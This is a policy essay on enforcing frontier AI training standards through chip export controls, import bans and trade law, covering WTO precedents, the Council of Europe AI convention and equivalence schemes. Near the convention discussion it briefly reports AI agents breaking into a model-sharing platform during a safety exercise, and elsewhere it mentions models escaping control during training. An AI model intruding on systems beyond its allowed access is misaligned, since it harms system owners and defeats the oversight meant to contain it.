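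Beijing's refusal is a serious problem for any plan that treats chips as a reward. If a government would rather protect its own chip industry than import H200s, threatening to withhold them will not persuade it to change its training rules. But Beijing refused an older chip, and Chinese developers clearly want better ones. The day before Nvidia's announcement, Washington issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

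The same article reports a study of numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. The evidence is indirect, and the developers could have used chips abroad instead of smuggled ones. Still, it casts doubt on Belfield's 2024 judgement that evasion was small and insignificant.

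American policy was too unsteady to make a convincing threat, and a buyer that expects the supplier to relent has less reason to comply. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Refusing to sell chips may cost the supplier less than it seems. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, withholding chips costs the United States little while they are scarce, but would cost more once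 supply caught up with demand.

### Online services, open weights and cheaper training

Customs officers cannot stop a chatbot's answers from crossing a border. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to develop further. An import ban could still work against businesses. If state A made it illegal to sell an uncertified model or build a product on it, a bank in A would probably stop using one, because it is audited and has assets to lose. Some private users would get around the ban, but they bring the foreign developer much less revenue than large companies do.

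The wider version of the rule, which covers any goods whose supply chain includes uncertified AI, looks unworkable because inspectors could not tell from the goods how they were made. The circuit boards cleaned with CFCs posed the same problem. Some industries trace goods with chain-of-custody records, which can follow timber, for example, from the forest to the shop. Digital marks can do something similar for files, but a company that wants to hide its use of a model can leave them out. States would do better to apply the ban to models and to services that openly depend on them.

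Open-weight models are harder to deal with. If a developer in C publishes its weights, people in A can download them for free, and the developer may have no foreign sales to lose. No government can recall the copies, so a trade penalty can only deter C from allowing further releases. To prevent the first release, states would have to act earlier, through licences for training and publication in C or through control of the chips the developer needs. After a release, they could still prohibit companies from selling services based on the model, but this would not stop criminals from using their own copies.

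Open weights also weaken the threat to withhold hosted models. A country that loses access to the best hosted model can run the best open one, so it loses only the difference in quality. It would still need chips to serve millions of users, so chip suppliers would keep some influence.

Chip controls become less useful against any fixed level of capability as better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach it. A country that could not import enough chips to train a model this year might be able to train it a few years later with the chips it already had. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered data centres. He also expects that withholding chips would encourage this kind of research.

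At the frontier, the effect could be the opposite, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who have so far combined better algorithms with more compute. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, and that another increase of that size by 2030 would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A state that wants to compete at that scale depends heavily on a continuing supply of chips. A training standard has to keep a state below a particular level of danger, but chip controls are better suited to keeping it behind the leaders.

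### Rewards for states that comply

Members could also offer guaranteed benefits to states that comply. Suppose access to advanced chips is worth 10 to a government and applying the standard costs it 3. If *q* is its chance of getting chips when it complies and *r* its chance when it does not, it gains by complying only if

10 × (*q* − *r*) > 3

If compliant states always get chips and others never do, the government gains 10 from complying, at a cost of 3. But if suppliers refuse some compliant states, so that *q* is 0.7, and smuggling or a change of policy makes *r* 0.5, it gains only 2, which is less than the cost. Supplying compliant states more reliably, so that *q* rises to 0.9, would help as much as cracking down on smugglers enough to reduce *r* to 0.3.

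Trager and his colleagues weaken the promise of chip access by making certification necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. Supplier states could strengthen it by agreeing to approve sales to certified states within a fixed time, up to a stated quantity, while they remain certified. The United States is unlikely to give China such a guarantee, because it restricts chips for military reasons that a safety certificate would not remove. The promise would better suit countries such as India or the Gulf states, which want large data centres and do not threaten the American lead in AI.

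Some benefits would cost the suppliers less. Trager and colleagues want the new organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and help poorer states use it. The organisation could also send experts to help these states set up regulators. Belfield proposes a joint AI project between the United States, its allies and private companies, partly modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Countries that contributed more to the F-35 received more of its technology and got their aircraft sooner. An AI project could similarly give contributing states early access to its models, though poorer states might then have to wait.

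Suppliers also have to choose between benefits they can take back and benefits the recipient can rely on. They can easily withdraw hosted access from a state that breaks the treaty, but since June 2026 every foreign government has known that it could also lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Chips are more reassuring because the buyer keeps them, but a buyer that left the treaty could then use them for a forbidden training run.

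Two of the chip features that Belfield discusses could narrow this gap. Chips with slow connections to one another would be useful for running models but hard to combine into a cluster for frontier training, so members might sell them to states they did not fully trust. Other chips could stop working unless they regularly received a signed permission, which would let the supplier disable them after delivery. But few governments would want to run hospitals or banks on chips that a foreign official could switch off.

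A treaty could make hosted access more dependable by limiting the grounds for suspending it and requiring notice except in an emergency. Members could also keep approved models in data centres in several countries, so that no single government could shut them all off. Each additional copy of the weights would need protection from theft.

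## Would trade-linked enforcement be lawful, and would it survive retaliation?

States could probably make trade-linked enforcement lawful if they accepted foreign safety rules that differed from their own but worked equally well. Legality would give them little protection, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) can no longer reliably enforce its rulings, and the states most likely to object are also the best able to retaliate.

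### Which trade rules would apply?

Suppose states A, B and C all belong to the WTO, and A bans AI products from C, which is uncertified, but admits similar products from B, which is certified. Under the most-favoured-nation rule of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, any advantage A gives to one member's products must also go to similar products from every other member. A's ban breaks this rule because it treats B's products better than C's. The GATT also forbids most outright bans on imports and exports, so A would also break it by barring its companies from selling chips to C. In both cases A would need an exception.

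A hosted model is probably a service, and services fall under a parallel agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Trager and colleagues assume that trade law covers AI, but acknowledge that this is debatable because no agreement deals specifically with AI. They rely on earlier rulings about new technology, including one that China's commitments on distributing sound recordings also covered music sold online.

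Both agreements let a state take measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided it meets a condition that trade lawyers call the chapeau: the state must not use the measure for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed this condition in 2005, when it defended its ban on online gambling against a complaint from Antigua. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But an American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that it treated foreign companies equally.

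A government that restricted foreign AI would be asked whether it held its own developers to the same rules. The United States, for example, has no federal law that requires an assessment before training, so it would struggle to justify banning French models on the grounds that France had no such law.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical requirements for goods, such as chips, but not services. Governments may set such requirements for safety or national security, as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary. Governments should normally base the requirements on international standards where these exist, and a requirement that follows one is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Trager and colleagues suggest that their International AI Organization could write the standards. But the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe"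 tuna that a standard counts as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members, so standards written by a club that admitted states by invitation would not qualify.

### The necessity test

WTO panels consider four questions when deciding whether a restriction is necessary. Trager and colleagues take these questions from disputes over Korean beef and online gambling. The table applies them to the two main ways of enforcing an AI standard.

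| Question | Ban on models from uncertified states | Refusal to sell chips to uncertified states |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the interest at stake? | Very important, if the risk is to many lives | The same |
| How much does the measure contribute to protecting it? | Depends on whether lost sales change the other state's rules | More direct, but the state keeps the chips it has |
| How much does it restrict trade? | Completely | Completely |
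| Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available? | Testing each model before admitting it, for some risks | Selling chips under monitoring, once that is reliable |

Trager and colleagues are confident about the first question, arguing that the importance of saving lives would weigh heavily in favour of even a very restrictive measure. They say the answers to the second and fourth depend on how states design the controls, but they expect controls that reduce the risks from AI to pass.

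That proviso is the weakest part of their argument, because whether the controls reduce the risks is the main thing A would have to prove. If C's developer earns nearly all its money at home, A's import ban might not change how it trains models. The widest version of the ban, which covers any goods made with the help of uncertified AI, would be even harder to defend, because refusing to import accounting software does very little to prevent a dangerous training run. But A would not have to wait for proof that lives had been saved, because the Appellate Body accepted in a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres that a government could rely on projections if they showed that the ban was likely to make a material contribution to its objective.

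The fourth question depends on which danger A fears. If A fears that C's model will help users make weapons, A could test the model and admit it if it passed, which would restrict trade much less than a ban. Testing at the border would not help if the danger arose earlier, for instance because the model escaped control during training or a thief copied its weights. A's case for a ban is therefore strongest when A is concerned about training abroad. That raises the question of how far a state can use access to its market to change what happens in another country.

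### Turtles, shrimp and foreign rules

The main precedent on that question concerns sea turtles. Shrimp nets drown turtles unless the nets have an escape hatch called a turtle excluder device. The United States required its own trawlers to use the device and banned shrimp from countries without a similar programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate purpose, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They had also negotiated seriously with some of the affected countries but not with others. The United States kept the law and changed its guidelines. A country could now sell shrimp if it showed that its own programme protected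 turtles equally well, even without the device. Before refusing a country, officials had to explain why, suggest how it could qualify, and consider its reply.

Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in 2001. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a state may demand a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, because this leaves the exporting country free to choose the means. The guidelines did not have to mention Malaysia's conditions, as long as they were flexible enough to take those conditions into account. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so the judges did not decide whether its turtle programme would have qualified.

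The ruling also required the United States to keep making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an international agreement, but it did not require those efforts to succeed. American negotiators had wanted a binding agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, but several other governments preferred a non-binding one. State A would similarly have to offer C a real negotiation before banning C's models, but C could not keep its market access simply by refusing to agree.

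Trade law therefore favours accepting equivalent rules over requiring identical ones. Suppose A requires a report from an accredited private assessor before any training run above 10^25 FLOP, while China requires a ministry permit. A could ban Chinese models if it showed that the permits were much worse at stopping dangerous runs, but not simply because a ministry had issued them. A could still insist that both countries count FLOP the same way, since otherwise it could not tell whether the two systems covered the same runs.

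A ceiling on training is harder to defend under the ruling. If A's ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, C might argue that a limit of 2 × 10^26 with much stricter security was just as safe, and A would have to show that it was not. C would find that argument much harder to make if both states had accepted the lower figure in a treaty. Harmonised limits are therefore easier to enforce against states that have agreed to them than against outsiders, which trade penalties are supposed to persuade to join.

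Under the procedural parts of the ruling, a treaty that relied on the exception for life and health would also have to give foreign governments reasons, a chance to reply and a way to qualify for access, except perhaps in an emergency. The American order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 provided none of these and took effect within hours.

### The security exception

Governments might avoid these conditions by invoking national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or supplies for a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Trager and colleagues quote the first phrase to support their scheme but do not discuss these limits. A separate clause covers obligations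 under the UN Charter, which would help if the Security Council ordered a restriction, but the United States and China could each veto such an order.

The United States argues that each WTO member decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel ruled for the first time on a security claim, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that members have wide discretion but that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Russia won because the panel found that an emergency in its relations with Ukraine had existed since 2014.

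The United States lost when it used the exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, counts four rulings against the United States in December 2022. In the case China brought, the WTO (2022) found that the tariffs were not a response to war or a comparable emergency. Kobayashi's Japanese commentary on that case, *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required an emergency at least as grave as war and a measure linked to it in time.

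A routine certification scheme would have trouble meeting this standard. If Brazil had not yet passed a law on training, that would not create an emergency in its relations with the scheme's members. The security exception would fit better if inspectors discovered a forbidden training run that threatened many lives, or if members withheld chips that would supply a rival's armed forces. Governments would therefore need to rely on the life and health exception in ordinary cases, and could keep the security exception for a crisis.

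The United States wants to remove this limit. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asks members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that a panel would then only note that a member had invoked the exception. This would make it easy to defend an AI safety restriction as a security measure, but it would also let any government defend a protectionist tariff in the same way, including one imposed in retaliation for the AI restriction. Adopting the interpretation requires the support of three-quarters of the members.

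### What remains of WTO discipline in late 2026

The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. A panel's ruling binds the parties only after WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. CSIS reports that the United States did this with every ruling it lost on the security exception.

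In the steel dispute, for example, China had answered the American tariffs with its own, arguing that trade law allowed it to compensate for lost sales. In August 2023 a panel decided that this right did not apply to tariffs imposed for security reasons, so China's retaliation was unlawful too. CSIS expected China to use the same kind of appeal, which would leave both sets of tariffs in place.

WTO members still use its dispute system. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, called it a myth that the system had stopped functioning, though she accepted that appeals go "into the void". According to *After Yaoundé*, a commentary from the German research institute IDOS, about 60 members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators under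 an interim arrangement. They include China, Brazil and the European Union, but not the United States.

WTO law would therefore constrain some AI restrictions more than others. If the EU banned Chinese models, or the Netherlands blocked sales of chip-making machines to China, the dispute could end in a final ruling. But if the United States were on either side, the loser could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

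A final ruling may not change a large country's policy either. After the gambling case, the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market. A small exporter of AI services could likewise win a case against a much larger economy, and its permitted retaliation could have no effect.

The basic trade rules are weakening as well. The United States told the WTO in December 2025 that it no longer supported the most-favoured-nation principle, according to a critical letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025). According to the letter, Congress had written the principle into American law and was not consulted. CSIS's *MC14* estimates that the principle still covers 72% of world trade, but describes growing disregard for it, much of it through American tariffs and bilateral deals.

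The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that ministers from WTO members met in Cameroon in March 2026 but did not agree on an overall declaration. A long-standing agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions also expired. Unless another agreement forbids it, a state may now have more freedom to put a tariff on downloaded models, which would restrict trade less than a ban.

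A WTO case on the EU's carbon border charge could soon clarify the law on trade penalties for foreign production methods. The WTO set up a panel in September 2026, at Russia's request, to examine the charge, which is based on the emissions from making the imported goods. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) lists China, the United States, Japan and Britain among the 18 members that reserved the right to take part as third parties. An AI import rule would raise a similar issue, since it would also depend on how a foreign company made its product.

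### Tariffs against other countries' digital rules

The United States has also used trade linkage to remove foreign rules it dislikes. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Supporters of an AI treaty would use the same two instruments to enforce it.

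Brazil has challenged American tariffs at the WTO. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a 25% duty on most Brazilian goods and a 12.5% duty connected with allegations of forced labour. Both followed investigations under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that Washington considers unfair. An investigation of Brazil that began in July 2025 covered its rules on digital trade and electronic payments, as well as ethanol and deforestation, among other subjects, so digital rules were probably among the reasons for the 25% duty. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November 2026. It can't block a second request, but it could still stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

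These disputes show what the EU might face if it barred American models that had not passed an assessment, although none of them was about training frontier models. Washington could answer with tariffs on cars or wine, which would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. European car makers would then have a reason to lobby against the safety rule.

The United States can also use trade agreements to extend its own restrictions to other countries. The agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025 requires it to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from supplying items that those controls block. A similar clause could support an AI treaty by preventing a buyer refused by one country from turning to a seller in another.

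The Malaysian clause refers to whatever controls the United States has in force, not to a common safety standard. Alignment clauses can therefore reliably enforce a treaty only while American policy agrees with it. If an international body certified China and Washington still refused to sell it advanced chips, Malaysia would have to follow Washington. If Washington relaxed its controls for commercial reasons, as it did with the H200, the clause would not oblige Malaysia to keep withholding chips from a state that had failed certification.

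In September 2026 the United States went further and passed a law that lets the president impose tariffs of up to 100% on goods from certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas. TPM Consultants name India and China as possible targets. Trager and his colleagues would similarly penalise countries that keep trading with an uncertified state, but automatically rather than at a president's discretion.

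### China's fear of containment

Chinese officials worry that the United States could use safety rules to hold back China's technology industry. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion, also cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. American policy gives some grounds for this suspicion, since the H200 rules offered Chinese companies no better access in return for stricter safety practices.

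Even a neutral rule could look like an attempt to contain China. Thorbecke, citing Concordia AI, reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. If importing states required such results, the other five would have to start publishing them or lose sales. Beijing could call this discrimination, although the companies could comply at modest cost.

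The objection also serves China's interests because it gives China a reason to refuse foreign inspectors. China uses its own export controls for leverage too. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, then suspended them after reaching a truce with the United States a few weeks later. This suggests that either government could retaliate against a trade penalty strongly enough to make the other abandon it.

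The procedure from the shrimp case would answer part of China's objection. If the criteria were public, a Chinese application received a reasoned reply, and certification led to a fixed quantity of chips, China could test whether the rule was really about safety, but the United States is unlikely to promise the chips. Thorbecke would keep safety talks separate from tariffs and chip sales, arguing that neither side should bargain over risks that threaten both. Her argument is persuasive for talks between the United States and China, whose trade disputes could otherwise derail any safety agreement, but it has less force for a small state that wants chips and has no safety law.

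### Could Washington split a coalition?

The middle-power plan to prevent superintelligence depends on all members imposing penalties together, so that they share the cost of any retaliation. A critic of the plan objected that the United States could put pressure on members one at a time and make it attractive to be the first to leave. China also has its own means of doing this.

An example shows how a coalition could break up. Suppose ten states each gain 5 from membership, and Washington imposes a cost of 8 on each state that stays. Each member then loses 3 by staying. If each remaining member imposes a penalty of 0.5 on any state that leaves, the first to leave would lose 4.5, so all ten stay. But if Washington wins over four members with special offers, the next to leave would face penalties from only five others. It would lose 2.5 by leaving and 3 by staying, so it leaves, and the rest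 have even more reason to follow.

The plan's response called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a penalty of 1 from each remaining member would keep the last six together, since a member that left would face penalties totalling 5. But heavier penalties would make governments more reluctant to join, and members would have to impose them on allies while already under American pressure.

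Their main reply was that the coalition needs deep conviction, because a government that joined for superficial reasons would be easy to tempt away. A government would be hard to buy off if it believed that superintelligence would end its independence even in the best case, because the United States would dominate the world. This is plausible, but it means the trade penalties would serve to hold together states that were already convinced and would do little to persuade the others. A change of government could also end that conviction, as elections have repeatedly ended climate commitments.

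### What trade agreements already say about AI

Governments could put AI duties directly into trade agreements, which often have their own procedures for settling disputes, but so far they have promised very little. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) traces one of the earliest mentions of AI to a China–Mauritius agreement signed in 2019, which referred to it only in passing. The first separate article on AI came in a 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 agreements that deal with AI to some extent, and the WTO found explicit AI provisions in only 2% of trade and digital economy agreements.

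Most of these provisions say the parties will "endeavour" to cooperate, exchange information or promote responsible use. A state could hardly win a dispute over such a clause, because the other side would only have to show it had tried. Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to set dates by which these promises become binding, and to create a joint committee that can update definitions. They would also require governments to notify each other of AI incidents and give notice of new chip controls, except in urgent security cases.

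Some rules on data are much stronger. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, examined 16 agreements involving 50 countries and scored each from 1 to 5 on how prominently it treated a subject, where the provisions appeared and how binding the language was. Rules that protect cross-border data flows, or stop governments from requiring companies to keep data and computers in the country, were often binding, while provisions on open government data and domestic infrastructure were weak. The subjects that agreements covered had also converged faster than the strength of their commitments.

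These scores are weak evidence about AI safety. Khorana and Mahate count data rules as relevant to AI because developers need data and computing power, so an agreement can score well without requiring anyone to assess a model. Neither study identifies an enforceable limit on training.

The binding rules could hinder a training standard. Several agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its sale. An importing state that demanded a developer's training code for inspection might breach such a clause unless an exception applied. Kushe and Mugdha note that the agreements do not mention model weights or safety documents. States that plan to enforce an AI treaty through trade should check their agreements for source-code clauses and add an exception for safety inspections.

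## What can states agree on while each keeps its own rules?

States with different AI laws can agree to warn one another about serious incidents, count training compute the same way and share testing methods. They can also open their markets to foreign models on condition that the foreign rules work as well as their own. But a ceiling on training fails if a state with leading developers prefers to exceed it.

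### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI designed to bind states. The 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part.

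Each party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets out seven principles, including accountability, equality and reliability. It also requires legal remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and a process for finding and reducing risks. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the decision is its own. Parties can meet their obligations through laws, administrative measures or other means, much as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But inspectors can establish whether a state has chemical weapons far more easily than whether its use of AI respects democracy.

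Negotiators disagreed most about whether to cover private companies. The Americans wanted the convention to cover companies only if a state chose to include them, while the EU wanted them covered from the start. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but it declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

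The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations on how parties will address AI risks from companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. If a bank used a biased model to reject loan applicants, Norway would have to hold the bank to the convention's principle of equality. Ukraine could use a milder measure, such as a code of conduct, as long as it dealt with the risk.

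National security caused less disagreement between the United States and the EU, whose AI Act already exempts it. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. The convention excludes national defence altogether, as does the Council's founding statute, so it would not limit which models a military laboratory could train.

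The convention also excludes most civilian training, because it exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could spend three months on the example run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its government would have no obligations under the convention until the company made the model available. The EU's declaration is similarly limited to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems. The convention has no compute threshold and does not require a permit or an assessment before training.

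The research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and this limit may prove important. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If test agents broke into a hospital's records in the same way, a government could hardly claim that the test did not affect the patients' right to privacy.

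### Why so few governments have ratified it

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are.

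Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on his analysis, explains that governments can gain a reputation for supporting human rights by signing, without changing their laws in detail. Ratification takes more domestic work. It would also create a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how governments applied it but could not punish anyone.

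The delay is weaker evidence of reluctance than it may seem. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, and took two years and seven months to enter into force. If four states ratified the AI convention on 10 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, a wait of almost exactly the same length. Dozens of states outside Europe later joined the Budapest Convention.

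The treaty's content is a better reason for doubt. Negotiators got American and European signatures by letting each government decide how to treat companies, and by leaving out defence and most research. The same concessions in a treaty on frontier training would remove nearly everything it was meant to regulate.

### A framework with some firm duties

Villalobos and Maas want a framework convention that is more specific than this. They argue that it would suit AI better than a series of separate treaties that each address one problem and make no provision for the next. They would set firm obligations at once where governments already agree, rather than leave every difficult duty to a later protocol.

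A treaty on frontier training might start with a convention that creates a conference of the parties and a technical body, requires notice of serious incidents and fixes a method for counting compute. A later protocol could require an independent assessment before training. A government not ready for the protocol could still join the convention and share information with the others.

This method has a mixed record. Governments agreed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States signed but never ratified. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003, but its first protocol, on smuggling, did not enter into force until 2018.

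Delay would be especially harmful to a rule based on compute, because better algorithms steadily make a fixed threshold out of date. A protocol that took five years, as the Kyoto Protocol did, might regulate training runs of the wrong size from its first day.

A more serious objection is that governments may never agree to the protocols meant to follow a framework. Downs and colleagues argued that governments agree most easily to treaty duties that require them to change little, and a government that has joined a framework can claim to support AI safety while it blocks every protocol. Stricter duties can be dropped even within one legislature, as when California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it became law.

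Villalobos and Maas's model, which starts with shallow duties, is most useful if those duties produce measurements and evidence. A common method of counting compute would make a later limit easier to enforce, because governments would otherwise have to negotiate the method along with the limit. Incident notices could also change what governments want, if they showed that dangerous failures were more common than officials had believed. Another declaration that AI should respect human rights would not help enforce a later limit.

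### Accepting another state's rules

Suppose state B requires an independent assessment before any training run above 10^25 FLOP, while state A requires a ministry permit. A developer in A has completed the example run and wants to sell the model in B.

Under equivalence, A's government asks B's regulator to judge A's whole system. B's regulator first states the result it wants, for instance that nobody starts a run of this size until someone independent has looked for serious dangers. It then reads A's law, examines a sample of permits and checks whether the ministry has ever refused one. If A's system works about as well as B's, B admits the models that A has approved. B can limit its decision, perhaps by excluding models from A's government laboratories, and can later withdraw it without A's consent.

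Mutual recognition requires an agreement between the two states and has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, B keeps its own requirements but accepts reports from assessors in A. The developer deals only with an assessor at home, who tests the model against both A's and B's rules. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement for some products, including telecommunications equipment, since 1998.

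In the stronger version, B admits the model because it complies with A's rules. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), when it held that Germany had to admit a French liqueur that contained less alcohol than German law required. Companies can normally sell in every member state what they lawfully sell in one, unless the importing state has a good enough reason to object.

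When a state recognises another's approvals, it also accepts any errors in them. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the American aviation authority when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the American authority did, and the EU's regulator insisted on its own review before letting it fly again. A state that accepts foreign assessments of AI models would need the same right to stop relying on them at short notice.

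The number of decisions can also become a burden. If ten states judge one another's systems separately, each state judges nine others, which makes 90 equivalence decisions. Mutual recognition between every pair would take 45 agreements. Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, a single organisation would make ten decisions, but one mistaken certificate would open nine foreign markets at once.

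States would also have to avoid unintentionally accepting a third state's approvals. If state B accepts state A's approvals and A accepts state C's, a developer in C could reach B's market through A. B can prevent this by accepting only assessments that A's own assessors carried out.

### What happened to European data

The EU has long used equivalence for personal data. Companies can freely send Europeans' data to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. Otherwise they need another safeguard, usually a contract with standard terms. The Commission has approved countries with very different legal systems, including Argentina, Israel, Japan and New Zealand. To obtain approval in 2019, Japan added special rules for data from Europe, and it made a matching decision about the EU. Canada's approval covers only commercial organisations.

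The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission made special arrangements with it. Under the first, Safe Harbour, American companies could receive European data from 2000 if they promised to follow its privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data.

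The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in 2015. It held that a foreign country's protection of personal data had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, although the country could provide it by different means. Safe Harbour bound only the companies that joined, and American national security requirements overrode its principles. Europeans also had no effective way to challenge what American agencies did with their data.

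The Commission replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The court struck that down too, in 2020, because American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

In 2022 President Biden ordered the agencies to limit their surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a review body whose decisions bind them. The Commission approved a third arrangement the following year. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, lost in the EU's lower court in September 2025, and appealed.

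Conditional access thus had some effect on a great power. The United States kept its foreign surveillance programmes but accepted more limits and better remedies than it had offered in 2000. These concessions are less secure than a statute would be, because they rest on an executive order, which a president can revoke.

Both arrangements failed because of what government agencies could do, even where companies kept their promises. An equivalence decision on AI would have the same weakness. B might be satisfied with how A supervises its companies and then learn that A's intelligence service was training a larger model with no outside assessment. American critics complained that the EU was demanding limits on surveillance that EU law did not fully impose on member states' own agencies. A government that exempted its own military laboratories from an AI standard would invite the same complaint.

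A private citizen exposed the weakness of both arrangements. The Commission wanted transatlantic trade to continue and had approved each arrangement before the court examined it. Under an AI treaty, governments might approve one another's legal systems for similar reasons, especially if refusing meant losing access to the best models. Someone outside those governments would need the right to challenge an approval and access to enough evidence to do so.

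A mistaken approval would also be harder to correct for AI training than for data transfers. When a court annuls a decision that allowed data transfers, companies can stop the transfers or fall back on contracts. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years before the court struck it down. If developers in a wrongly approved state started four frontier runs a year, they would complete 60 in that time, and a court could not undo the harm from any of them. If approvals expired after two years unless the regulator renewed them, developers would complete eight runs before the approval came up for renewal.

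### The dialogue between the United States and China

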